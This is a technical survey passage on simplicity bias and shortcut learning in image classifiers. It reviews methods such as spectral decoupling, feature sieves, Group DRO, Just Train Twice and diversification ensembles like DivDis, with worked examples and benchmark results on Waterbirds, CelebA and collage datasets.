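A stronger bias raised accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 by about two points but lowered accuracy under attack by nearly 15. The average over corruptions combines opposite effects. When β was lowered from 1 to 0.7, accuracy on blurred images rose from 92.3% to 93.9%, while accuracy under one kind of noise fell from 38.6% to 26.2%. A network that responds less to fine detail should be more accurate on blurred images, but the smoothing evidently did not protect it from noise.

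The adversarial accuracies depend heavily on the attack. The unmodified network kept 88.3% accuracy under BIM but only 41.2% under PGD, although both attacks used the same maximum change to each image. Smoother functions may also give an attacker more useful gradients, which would make the network look more fragile than it is. However, Chang and colleagues found the same trend in a CLIP vision transformer, whose bias they changed by rescaling its normalisation layers. Weakening the bias raised its accuracy under PGD from 21.7% to 32.5%, which smoothing cannot explain.

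The evidence from iWildCam is weaker. Chang and colleagues report that the ResNet-50 did best at β = 0.9, but they averaged the out-of-distribution score with the score on familiar conditions, and the out-of-distribution score alone fell slightly. The vision transformer's out-of-distribution score rose from 24.7 to about 26.6 both when they weakened the bias and when they strengthened it, which looks more like noise than support for their conclusion that this model needs a weaker bias on this dataset.

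Without further training, smoothing raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.4% to 73.5%, but it gave no improvement on three of the eight datasets. These results somewhat overstate the benefit, because Chang and colleagues report the best β for each dataset and ordinary ReLU was among the options, so the reported accuracy could not fall below the ReLU baseline.

None of these tests reverses a correlation the way the rare groups in Waterbirds do. The gains on CIFAR-10.1 are therefore consistent with Mingard and colleagues' case for simplicity, but they aren't evidence that a stronger simplicity bias would help against shortcuts.

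### What pretraining and scale change

Pretraining on ImageNet does not remove reliance on shortcuts. Sagawa and colleagues trained a pretrained network on Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy was only 60%. But pretraining probably reduces that reliance, since Qiu and colleagues report that networks with random initial weights never learn to recognise the birds.

Gaps between groups can survive pretraining too. Bell and Sagun trained a new last layer on a frozen, pretrained ResNet-18 to recognise 138 kinds of object in Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from households at different income levels. Each quarter of the income range had the same number of images. Accuracy on the poorest quarter fell further behind the others than expected from training on each quarter separately, though the mix of objects also differed between quarters.

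Among the networks that Burgert and colleagues tested, CLIP came closest to the human results. They suggest that learning to match images with text encourages networks to use cues more as humans do. CLIP kept 75.8% of its accuracy after the 6 × 6 shuffle, compared with 63.6% for a ViT of the same size. But DeiT, which is also the same size and was trained without text, kept 73.0%, so text may have contributed little. Size doesn't explain much of the variation either. Better training alone raised the share of accuracy that a ResNet-50 kept from 27.6% to 61.8%, while EfficientNet, which has slightly more parameters than ResNet-50, kept only 24.0%.

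Comparisons of networks of different sizes give mixed results. Bell and Sagun found that widening a ResNet-18 lowered their amplification factor almost to 1. They also cite earlier experiments in which larger networks usually relied more on spurious features, though this effect reversed as the groups became more balanced. Chang and colleagues compared CLIP's ResNet-50 with the deeper ResNet-101. Before further training, the ResNet-101 was slightly more sensitive to low image frequencies relative to high ones, which is a stronger simplicity bias by their measure. After both networks were trained on CIFAR-10, the order reversed, with ratios of 0.57 for the ResNet-101 and 1.59 for the ResNet-50.

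All the CLIP models in these two studies are small by the standards of 2026, and neither study tests them on images that break a known spurious correlation. The results show that pretraining and training methods change which cues a network uses, but not whether much larger models rely less on shortcuts or just on different ones. If pretraining makes complex rules easier to learn, as Marty and colleagues suggest, pretrained models should rely less on simple shortcuts. But pretraining could also make a complex shortcut easier to learn if the pretraining images contain it often enough.

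## Changing the loss, the data or the architecture of one network

Pretraining changes which cues a network uses, but developers have little control over the change. Researchers have tried to get more direct control by changing the loss, the training data or the architecture. Their methods differ in how much a developer must know about the shortcut. The most demanding methods require a group label for every training image, recording, for example, whether a bird is over land or water. Others need group labels only for a *validation set*, the held-out images used to choose a method's settings.

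### Penalising large logits

If gradient starvation is the problem, one remedy is to stop the first feature from making the network so confident. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed this in *Gradient Starvation* under the name *spectral decoupling*. It replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on the logit *f*(*x*):

$$\ell = \log(1+e^{-m}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}f(x)^2$$

Without the penalty, a larger margin *m* always lowers the loss. The penalty gives each image a best margin, where λ*m* = 1/(1 + e^m). This margin is about 1.6 for λ = 0.1 and 3.4 for λ = 0.01, and it is the same for images that follow the shortcut and images that break it. In the two-dimensional experiment described earlier, where a narrow gap had made the network ignore the vertical coordinate, the penalty restored the curved boundary.

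This does not guarantee that a network will learn every feature. On the collages, the digit alone could give every image a margin of 1.6, and learning the vehicle would then not reduce the penalised loss. Lim and colleagues' linear networks also kept favouring the common clusters under a very strong penalty.

On Colored MNIST, where the correlation between colour and label reverses at test time, spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. Its accuracy on the training images fell from 91.1% to 70.0%. Colour alone would have given about 85% on those images, so the network must have used the digit's shape in many of the images where shape and colour indicated different labels. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues designed for this dataset, reached 67.1% test accuracy, but it needs several training sets with different correlations.

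The network still used the colour, however. On blank images with only a misleading colour, it scored 9.4%, the same as the standard network. Pezeshki and colleagues found that its predictions from colour were much less confident, so the digit could outweigh the colour.

The variant used for CelebA pulls each logit towards a chosen value γ instead of zero, with a separate λ and γ for each class. The rarest group, blond men, has 1,387 of about 162,000 training images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Some of the gain may have come from γ values that make the network predict "blond" more often, which would help blond men even if the network had learned nothing new about hair.

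### Erasing what early layers can read

Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, try to remove simple features instead of limiting their influence. They assume that simple features become readable in early layers and then crowd out complex ones. Their method alternates between ordinary training and two extra steps:

1. Attach a small auxiliary classifier to an intermediate layer and train it to predict the label. Its gradients do not reach the main network, so it can only use features that are already there.
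2. At regular intervals, freeze the auxiliary classifier and adjust the layers below it so that it can no longer tell the classes apart.

The second step minimises a "forgetting loss", the cross-entropy between the auxiliary classifier's probabilities p_k and equal probabilities for all *n* classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_f = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k$$

With two classes, this loss is about 2.3 when the auxiliary classifier is 99% sure of its answer, and it falls to its minimum of 0.69 when the two probabilities are equal. A developer controls which features the sieve removes by choosing which layer to attach the auxiliary classifier to and how many layers to give that classifier.

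Tiwari and Shenoy tested the sieve on a two-digit version of Colored MNIST in which both colour and shape always matched the label. When they randomised the colours at test, accuracy was 99.5% with the sieve and 57.0% with standard training.

The sieve worked less well on the collages. Accuracy with randomised vehicles fell to 48.9%, which shows that the network no longer relied on the digit. But accuracy with randomised digits was only 62.4%, slightly above the 58.1% for standard training and far below the 95.4% that Shah and colleagues' network reached on the vehicles alone.

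The two scores also suggest that the network had become worse at classifying ordinary collages. Randomising one half creates a conflict in about half of the images, and in each conflict the network must side with either the digit or the vehicle. A network that classified every ordinary collage correctly would therefore have scores that add up to 150%, however it resolved the conflicts. The sieve's scores add up to 111%, which implies an ordinary accuracy of about 61%. (The scores for standard training add up to 158%, more than this arithmetic allows, so the estimate is rough.)

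The sieve gave better results on photographs. Biased Activity Recognition (BAR) contains photographs of six activities. Its training images all show typical backgrounds, such as rocks for climbing, while its test images show unusual ones, such as ice. A pretrained ResNet-18 scored 35.3% after standard training and 65.8% with the sieve. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier networks had misclassified, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 40.0% with the sieve. The networks in the ImageNet-A test were trained on ImageNet-9, a subset of ImageNet, and the one trained with the sieve started from ImageNet weights. Pretraining may therefore explain part of the gain if the competing methods did not start from the same weights.

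The workshop paper *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a modified sieve and, separately, a penalty on correlated neurons that should push them towards different features.

### Depending less on a simple model

A developer can also train a deliberately simple model first and then penalise the final network for resembling it. This is the approach of Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2023), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*. The penalty is the *conditional mutual information* between the two models' predictions, ŷ for the final network and ŷ_s for the simple one:

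$$I(\hat{y};\,\hat{y}_s \mid y)$$

This measures how much information one model's prediction gives about the other's when the label *y* is already known. Without conditioning on *y*, the penalty would discourage accuracy in the final network, because two accurate models agree on most images.

Suppose the simple model classifies images in the Waterbirds dataset by background alone, which makes it right for 95% of waterbirds. Within that class, a final network that copied it would share about 0.29 bits of information with it per image. A final network that recognised every bird correctly would share none, because its prediction would never vary within a class.

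When the simple feature always matches the label, as in the collages, the simple model gives the same answer for every image in a class. If the penalty is computed from answers alone, it is then zero for any final network. Probabilities could still vary from one image to another, but they would carry a much weaker signal. Vasudeva and colleagues experimented on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. In all four, the spurious feature does not match the label for some examples.

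### Balancing groups that the developer knows

When every training image has a group label, the developer can target the worst group directly. Sagawa and colleagues' method, *group distributionally robust optimisation* or Group DRO, replaces the average loss with the largest of the groups' average losses:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here n_g is the number of images in group *g*. In practice the training program keeps a weight for each group and, at every step, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the group's loss. Waterbirds on land make up 1% of the images but soon get a far larger share of the weight.

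Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises the training images. Every group's loss is then close to zero, so changing the group weights has little effect. Group DRO therefore needs early stopping or a strong penalty on the network's weights.

Balancing the groups also changes the trade-off that Marty and colleagues describe between the complexity of a rule and its errors. The background leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about each label in the original Waterbirds images and a full bit in balanced data. If the bird leaves no uncertainty, the bird rule becomes the shorter description with 29% as many images as it would need without balancing. The real benefit is probably smaller, because repeating 56 photographs of waterbirds on land adds no new information about waterbirds.

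### Guessing which images are exceptions

Group labels are often unavailable, so several methods try to infer them. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021) trains a first network for a short time, then trains a second from scratch with extra weight on the images that the first misclassified.

If 95 of 100 training images follow the correlation between bird and background, a first network that has learned only the background misclassifies exactly the other 5. Counting each of those 5 images 19 times gives them a total weight of 95, the same as the rest. The background then predicts the correct label for only half the total weight, so the second network has to use the birds.

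Now suppose the first network has already learned something about birds. It gets 3 of the exceptions right but misclassifies 10 ordinary images in which the bird is hard to see. The second network then trains with the following weights.

| Images | Correctly classified at first | Misclassified at first | Total weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the correlation | 85 × 1 | 10 × 19 | 275 |
| Break the correlation | 3 × 1 | 2 × 19 | 41 |

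The background still predicts the correct label for 87% of the total weight. The result also depends heavily on when the first network stops training. If it trains until it fits all 100 images, it misclassifies none, and the second run is just standard training.

### When a network learns both features at once

Just Train Twice assumes that the network learns the spurious feature first, so images that don't fit it have a higher loss. Fazla and Hashemi's theorem guarantees this difference in loss early in training for very wide networks, but only when their condition for a head start holds.

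Qiu and colleagues constructed cases in which it fails. They tested Just Train Twice and a similar method, Spare, by comparing the images each method identified as exceptions with the true exceptions. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard score, the number of images in both sets divided by the number in at least one. In the second example above, 2 images are in both sets and 15 are in at least one, so the score is 0.13.

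On parity features, which the network learns one after the other, both methods found the exceptions well. On staircase features, which it learns together, and on a harder version of the collages, the Jaccard score never reached 0.5. When Qiu and colleagues trained networks on the reweighted data, worst-group accuracy did not improve, although a score slightly below 0.5 does not rule out a useful reweighting. For example, a method that flagged all 5 exceptions in a set of 100 images, along with 6 ordinary images, would score 0.45, and counting each flagged image 19 times would still reduce the background's reliability from 95% to 68%.

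They conclude that the usual benchmarks make these methods look better than they are, because the spurious feature in them is much simpler than the core feature. A developer with an unfamiliar dataset would not know whether the same was true of its features.

### Repeating the images that a network learns slowly

A gentler form of reweighting can improve accuracy even when the data contains no shortcut. *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* (Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) starts from *sharpness-aware minimisation*, or SAM. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, but it doubles the training time.

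Nguyen and colleagues analyse a two-layer convolutional network on images that always contain a weak feature and usually a strong one. They prove that SAM keeps the network's responses to the two features closer together early in training than gradient descent does. Their method, USEFUL, tries to get a similar effect by changing the data:

1. Train the network for a few epochs.
2. Within each class, sort the images into two clusters according to the network's outputs.
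3. Add one extra copy of every image in the cluster with the higher average loss.
4. Start training again from the original weights.

In the example with 100 images, a perfect clustering would raise the share of exceptions from 5% to only 9.5%, so USEFUL only weakly corrects a strong shortcut. Nguyen and colleagues designed it for test images from the same source as the training images. In 2024, they believed that combining it with SAM and a standard way of randomly altering the images had given the best accuracy yet for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and several other datasets.

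Weakening the simplicity bias also improved ordinary accuracy, which complicates the case that the bias helps it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a network which learns a useful feature late tends to memorise the images that contain it. However, they assume clean labels, and mislabeled images would probably also end up in the high-loss cluster. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports relative gains of up to 18% from a similar method for language models on mathematical problems.

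### Selecting a tenth of the training images

Fazla and Hashemi remove images instead of repeating them. They train two networks only to score the images, then train a third on a small selection.

The first network is meant to learn the shortcut. After each epoch, every image gets a new weight

$$w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\ell_i}{\text{median loss}}\right)$$

An image with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with ten times that loss gets a weight near zero, so training concentrates on images whose loss is already low.

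The second network is meant to learn what the first one missed. *Logit correction* adds the logarithm of the first network's probabilities to the second network's logits before computing the loss. Suppose the first network gives the label suggested by the background a probability of 95%. Before the second network has learned anything, each image that follows the correlation has a gradient factor of 0.05, and each exception has one of 0.95. With 95 images that follow the correlation and 5 exceptions, each group contributes 4.75 in total. Their effects on a background feature cancel out, so the bird is more useful to learn.

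Each image then has two scores, its average loss during the training of each network. Fazla and Hashemi use the first score to separate likely exceptions from ordinary images. They select the likely exceptions first, then fill the remaining places with ordinary images that cover the whole range of the second score, from easy birds to hard ones. For larger selections, they instead take the ordinary images with the easiest core features. They then train a standard network on the selected images.

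Selecting 10% of the training images suits Waterbirds particularly well. The selection has about 480 images, and half of them would be exceptions if it included all of the roughly 240 in the training set. A developer who did not know how common the exceptions were could not rely on getting this balance. In the version of Colored MNIST used in the same experiments, only 0.5% of the images are exceptions, so they could make up at most 5% of the selection. The method still did well there, so balance cannot fully explain its success. The method depends on the first network learning the shortcut before the core feature, which makes it vulnerable to Qiu and colleagues' counterexample.

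### Building a preference into the architecture

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022) took the unusual approach of strengthening a preference for simplicity. Their *OccamNets* have several exits at different depths, and training encourages the network to classify each image at the earliest exit that can do so and to base its answer on few regions of the image. The network can still use more layers or regions when an image requires them. Shrestha and colleagues reported that OccamNets, which need no group labels, matched or outperformed debiasing methods that used ordinary architectures.

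The feature sieve erases features that early layers can compute, while OccamNets use them where possible, so the two methods cannot both suit the same shortcut. OccamNets also favor using few image regions, which should help on Waterbirds, where the bird covers less of the image than the background. It should not help with the X-ray scans, where the shortcut was a small metal token. On the collages, an early exit could predict the label from the digit alone.

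Developers can also search for a suitable architecture automatically, much as Teney and colleagues searched for activation functions. Tiwari and Shenoy compared their sieve with one such method, NAS-OoD, on photographs of animals in unfamiliar surroundings. NAS-OoD reached 88.7% accuracy, the sieve 86.2% and standard training 75.9%.

### Group labels hidden in the tuning

Fazla and Hashemi's 2026 comparison shows which methods use group labels in training and which use them in validation. Besides Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, it includes MetaShift (photographs in different contexts) and UrbanCars-B (cars in misleading surroundings). The table gives worst-group accuracy.

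| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, classes balanced | no | no | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Standard, groups balanced | yes | yes | 90.0% | 81.5% | 75.7% | 74.5% |
| Group DRO | yes | yes | 91.4% | 58.7% | 74.1% | 71.3% |
| Just Train Twice | no | yes | 86.0% | 74.0% | – | – |
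| Logit correction | no | yes | 90.5% | 71.3% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | no | yes | 92.1% | 74.2% | 75.2% | 77.5% |
| Fazla and Hashemi | no | no | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

The new method, which uses no group labels, scores highest on three of the four datasets. But most of the other methods' scores on Waterbirds and Colored MNIST come from earlier papers, whose training set-ups may differ. Standard training alone scored 60.0% on Waterbirds in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments and 81.2% in the new ones. That difference is about twice the new method's improvement over its own baseline.

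Fazla and Hashemi also trained networks on random selections of the same size with equal numbers from each group. These networks scored 92.7% on Waterbirds and 84.0% on UrbanCars-B, so the new method did about as well on those two datasets as simple balancing with known groups. Its advantage was clearer on MetaShift, where the networks trained on balanced selections scored 70.1%. On Colored MNIST, those networks averaged 71.7%, but their scores varied widely between runs.

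Methods that train without group labels often still need those labels for choosing settings. An ordinary validation set has the same correlation as the training set, so tuning on it would favor settings that make the network rely on the background. Qiu and colleagues note that almost all such methods assume a balanced validation set is available for extensive tuning.

The extra information can be easy to miss when it is used only for tuning. Tiwari and Shenoy say that the sieve needs no prior knowledge of spurious features, but for CelebA they chose its settings by average accuracy across groups, which requires gender labels for the validation images. On BAR, the sieve scored 65.8% when they tuned it on held-out training images and 72.1% when they tuned it on a fifth of the test images. For the collages, they randomised the digits in the validation set, which required knowing that the digit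 was the feature to suppress.

Spectral decoupling raises the same concern. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned it for Colored MNIST on the test environment, as was customary for that dataset, and warn that developers cannot normally do this. *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) lists six candidate values for each λ and four for each γ, which makes 576 combinations when each of two classes has its own λ and γ. In one experiment, the researchers tuned this two-class version directly on the test images.

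A developer who has group labels for a validation set can also retrain the last layer on those images. In the 2026 comparison, this did better than Just Train Twice on Waterbirds and about as well on Colored MNIST. Both methods used group labels for validation data.

### Removing a shortcut without adding a feature

High worst-group accuracy does not show that a network has learned more features. On Waterbirds, a network can reach it by ignoring the background and relying on one feature of the bird. Fazla and Hashemi's method lowered average accuracy on this dataset from 98.0% to 92.8%, as expected if the network had stopped using the background, which helps with most images.

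Decodability can help distinguish suppressing one feature from learning another. On CelebA, Tiwari and Shenoy found that the sieve made gender harder to decode from the upper layers and hair colour easier, so its effect was partly suppression and partly learning. Its effect on the collages was nearly all suppression.

Suppression is also less useful when there are several shortcuts. Li, Evtimov and colleagues, who created the UrbanCars images in 2023, reported that reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on another. Balancing each type of bird across land and water backgrounds, for instance, would not stop a network from using a photographer's watermark that appeared mostly on waterbird pictures.

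## Training several models or outputs to disagree

Most methods that change a single network require a developer to decide, directly or through tuning, which feature the network should stop using. A developer can postpone that decision by training several classifiers that fit the training images by different rules, then using further information to choose between them. On the collages, one classifier would ideally follow the digit and another the vehicle. A single labelled image of a zero above a truck would then show which classifier gives the intended answers.

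*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes the first step as a search among all functions with low loss on the training distribution. Training several networks from different random weights explores these functions poorly when one feature is much simpler than the rest, as Shah and colleagues' ensembles showed. Researchers have therefore forced the networks to differ by constraining their gradients, outputs, inputs, weights or internal activations.

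### Relying on different parts of the image

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, compare classifiers by their *input gradients*, which measure how much a classifier's score would change if each input value changed slightly. They train many classifiers in parallel on the same labelled images and minimise

$$\sum_i R(g_i) + \lambda\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_k \nabla g_i(h_k)\cdot\nabla g_j(h_k)$$

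Here R(g_i) is the ordinary training loss of classifier *i*, and h_k is the input for training image *k*. The dot product is large when two classifiers respond to the same inputs in the same way.

Suppose a collage consists of two numbers, one for the digit and one for the vehicle, each 1 for class A and −1 for class B. A classifier whose score is the digit has the gradient (1, 0), and one whose score is the vehicle has the gradient (0, 1). The dot product of these gradients is 0, whereas the dot product for two digit classifiers is 1. All of these classifiers give the same answers on the training images, but on an unfamiliar pairing such as a zero above a truck, the digit classifier scores 1 and the vehicle classifier scores −1. The penalty doesn't require images of unfamiliar pairings because it changes how the classifiers behave near the training images.

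Teney and colleagues tested this on collages with four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In the 51,200 training images, each block alone determined the label. Each of four test sets kept one block informative and randomised the others. The classifiers were small fully connected networks given shrunken greyscale images, so even a network trained with only the vehicle informative reached 68.7%. The table gives the accuracy of the best network in each set.

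| Networks | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with only that block informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 ordinary networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 with spectral decoupling | 99.1% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 49.9% |
| 8 with the gradient penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 with the gradient penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
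| 96 with the gradient penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

Picking the best of 96 networks on a test set overstates the result, but only slightly here, because each test set has 10,240 images and a network that guesses would nearly always score between 49% and 51%. The gains are real, but for the vehicle, the best network closed only about 60% of the gap between guessing and the 68.7% ceiling. Each network typically did well on only one of the four test sets, so different networks learned different features, but each still used about one.

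Teney and colleagues had to train the networks at the same time. They first tried training them one after another, penalising each new network for resembling the earlier ones, but could not get this to work as well. Each network differed only slightly from the one before. On the collages, a new network would use another pixel of the same digit, and none used a different block, even after a very large number of networks. The penalty is the same for two classifiers that use separate pixels of the digit as for a digit classifier and a vehicle classifier, because both pairs have perpendicular gradients.

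### Making two outputs independent

DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, compares answers instead of gradients. It needs a second set of images, without labels, in which the features no longer always go together. One network has two or more output layers, or *heads*, that share the layers below. All the heads learn to label the training images correctly. On the unlabelled images, training also minimises the *mutual information* between each pair of heads, which is the amount that one head's answer reveals about the other's:

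$$I(\hat{y}_1;\hat{y}_2)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

An example set of 100 unlabelled collages has 25 of each pairing: zero above car, zero above truck, one above car and one above truck. The table shows the answer counts for three possible pairs of heads.

| Pair of heads | Both A | A, then B | B, then A | Both B | Shared information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
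| Digit and digit | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 bit |
| Digit and vehicle | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 bits |
| Digit and reversed digit | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 bit |

When both heads follow the digit, each of the two possible outcomes contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5 bits. When one head follows the digit and the other follows the vehicle, every fraction in the formula is 1, so every logarithm is 0.

The last row shows why Lee and colleagues do not simply reward disagreement. A head that reverses the digit head's predictions disagrees with it on all 100 images, twice as many as the vehicle head does, but uses the same feature. The reversed head scores no better than a copy on mutual information.

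In this example, independence also leaves the vehicle rule as the second head's only option. The head must answer A as often for ones as for zeros. If it has learned the training labels, it answers A for the 25 zeros above cars and B for the 25 ones above trucks. The number of A answers for zeros and ones can then match only if it answers A for all 25 ones above cars and B for all 25 zeros above trucks.

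A head that gave the same answer to every unlabelled image would also share no information with the other heads. DivDis can discourage this with another loss term, which penalises a head if its proportions of each answer differ from those the developer expects. Each training step takes about twice as much compute as in standard training, because the network processes a batch of labelled images and a batch of unlabelled ones.

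### Labelling the images in dispute

To choose a head, Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled images by how much the heads' predictions differ, label the top few, and keep the head that gets most of them right. In the collage example, the digit and vehicle heads disagree on 50 images. If the first of these shows a zero above a truck and its label is B, the digit head is wrong and the vehicle head is right.

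Labelling random images would also work, but the heads would agree on half of them. Choosing images on which the heads disagree becomes more useful as unfamiliar pairings become rarer. If the heads disagreed on only 1 image in 100, a developer would have to label about 100 random images to find one.

One label is enough to choose between the heads only if they follow their features perfectly. Suppose the vehicle head is right on 70% of the images where the heads disagree. With two classes, the digit head must be right on the other 30%, so choosing with one label would pick the digit head 30% of the time. Choosing with 15 labels would pick the vehicle head 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues normally use two heads and 16 labels.

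In the DivDis paper's experiments, the method improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by more than 15% when no method could use background labels for tuning. In harder versions of the paper's tasks, where the spurious feature always matched the training label, DivDis with four labels from the test conditions did better than two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

In these comparisons, DivDis uses unlabelled images from the test conditions, which many single-network methods don't use. Those images include the rare combinations of features, so they show that the features don't always occur together, but not which one the classifier should use. Lee and colleagues defend the comparisons by pointing out that earlier methods used labelled images from the test conditions to tune their settings.

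A person could also choose a head without new labels, by looking at maps of the image regions that influence each head. This would be easy for the collages, where the digit and vehicle occupy different halves, but harder when telling shape from texture, because they occupy the same pixels.

### Disagreement depends on the unlabelled images

*Agree to Disagree* (2022) gives a geometric argument for diversity. The rule that works best in the new conditions is unknown, and a single trained model may be far from it. A set of models spread widely over the rules that fit the training data is more likely to include one close to it. The method, called D-BAT, trains its models in turn. The first trains normally, and each later one fits the same labels while disagreeing with its predecessors on unlabelled images. (*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024), which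 removes the need for a separate set of unlabelled images, describes the same approach as training all the models in parallel.)

For two classes, a suitable penalty for agreement is

$$-\log\left[p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\right]$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to class A. If both are 0.99, the penalty is about 3.9. If one is 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is about 0.02.

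This penalty and mutual information favour different mixtures of unlabelled images. The table compares a perfect digit classifier with a perfect vehicle classifier on 100 collages as the pairings missing from the training set become more common. The two missing pairings are equally frequent.

| Unfamiliar pairings in 100 | Images on which the two disagree | Shared information |
| --- | --- | --- |
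| 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| 10 | 10 | 0.53 bits |
| 50 | 50 | 0 bits |
| 90 | 90 | 0.53 bits |
| 100 | 100 | 1 bit |

With 50 unfamiliar pairings, minimizing mutual information selects exactly the desired pair of classifiers. A penalty on agreement also pushes the second model to disagree on the other 50 images, where both models should agree according to the training labels. With 100 unfamiliar pairings, the vehicle classifier fully satisfies the penalty on agreement, but its mutual information with the digit classifier is a full bit, so DivDis would prefer a second head that followed the digit in half of the images. With no unfamiliar pairings, neither method has any images that distinguish the digit from the vehicle.

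In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit and colleagues (2024) tested both methods and found that each worked best with a different mixture of unlabelled images and could do much worse with other mixtures. The choice of architecture and pretraining also mattered. In standard tests that included Waterbirds, using the second-best choice instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. The best choice also depended on the unlabelled images, and training more models did not remove these problems.

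Pretraining matters because models can disagree about real images in many more ways than the four pairings allow. Suppose the unlabelled collages are slightly darker than the training collages. A second model could classify the brighter images by their digit and reverse that answer for the darker ones. It would label every training image correctly and disagree with the first model on every unlabelled one, without learning anything about vehicles.

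Minimising mutual information would penalise that reversal, but a head could still classify the dark images by an irrelevant property that divides them evenly, such as whether the digit leans to the left. Its answers could then be independent of the digit head's but just as useless. Whether the head learns the vehicle or the slant depends on which is easier to extract, so these methods still rely on an inductive bias to find the second feature. A network pretrained on photographs of vehicles would probably learn the vehicle first.

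### Removing what earlier networks used

Morwani and colleagues make networks differ without using unlabelled images. They train one network, remove from the inputs the small subspace that accounts for its output, train a second network on what remains, and combine the two. In the tiny dataset with the numbers *u* and *v*, the first network would use *u*, and the second would receive only *v*. They reported that the combined networks withstood random noise in the inputs considerably better than an ordinary ensemble. The method works best when the simple feature occupies few directions, because the second network can still use any part of the feature that lies outside the removed subspace.

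Yunis removes directions from the weights of every layer. After training a network on the collages, Yunis applies singular value decomposition to each weight matrix and stores the three input directions with the largest singular values. The next network starts from new random weights. At every step, its gradients lose any part that lies along the stored directions:

$$\nabla W \leftarrow \nabla W\,(I-VV^\top)$$

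The columns of *V* are the stored directions, and each round of training adds three more per matrix.

To test which feature a network relies on, Yunis replaces the digit with one from the other class and keeps the original label, then does the same with the vehicle. A network that uses only the digit gets every image wrong when the digit changes, but its accuracy stays the same when the vehicle changes. The first networks behaved this way. In later rounds, changing the digit caused less than 50% error and changing the vehicle caused more than 60%, so the networks had come to rely mainly on the vehicle.

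The networks turned to the vehicle only once little of the digit signal was left. In the first round, the two strongest directions in the first layer were detectors for the two digits. In later rounds, the networks used finer and finer curves in the digit. This resembles the failure that Teney and colleagues saw when they trained networks in sequence, except that here each round permanently removed some of the ways to read the digit. The networks also became less accurate on ordinary new collages in later rounds.

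Yunis also trained probes to tell cars from trucks using the combined activations of five networks. Accuracy was 65.1% for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for those from late rounds. The late figure has an uncertainty of 3.9 points, nearly as large as the 4.2-point difference, so the change in reliance is much better supported than the change in decodability.

### Making activations differ

Removing directions did not help with larger networks. Yunis trained ensembles of ResNet-18s on small versions of the ImageNet photographs, then trained a linear classifier on the ensembles' activations to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The classifier's score measures how much useful information the whole ensemble contains about a different set of images.

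| Networks trained on ImageNet | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- |
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Ordinary ensemble | 29.8% |
| Ensemble with earlier directions removed | 30.4% |
| Ensemble with a penalty on similar activations | 35.7% |

The ordinary ensemble beat the single wide network, which had about 16 times as many parameters as each ensemble member. Removing directions added only 0.6 points, about the size of the uncertainty. Yunis suspects that the networks relearned the same features in a different arrangement. A network can move a feature to other directions in one layer and undo the change in the next, so new directions in the weights do not guarantee new information.

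The penalty in the last row avoids this problem by comparing how two networks relate images to one another. Let the rows of *X* and *Y* be the centred activations of two networks for the same batch of images. Then XXᵀ lists how similar each pair of images is within the first network, and *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, measures how well this list matches the one for the second network:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert}$$

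Reordering a network's units does not change this score. (The thesis prints a formula that multiplies the matrices in an order that would make the score depend on unit order, but the text describes the version above.) The networks train one at a time, and each batch adds a penalty for similarity to one randomly chosen earlier network.

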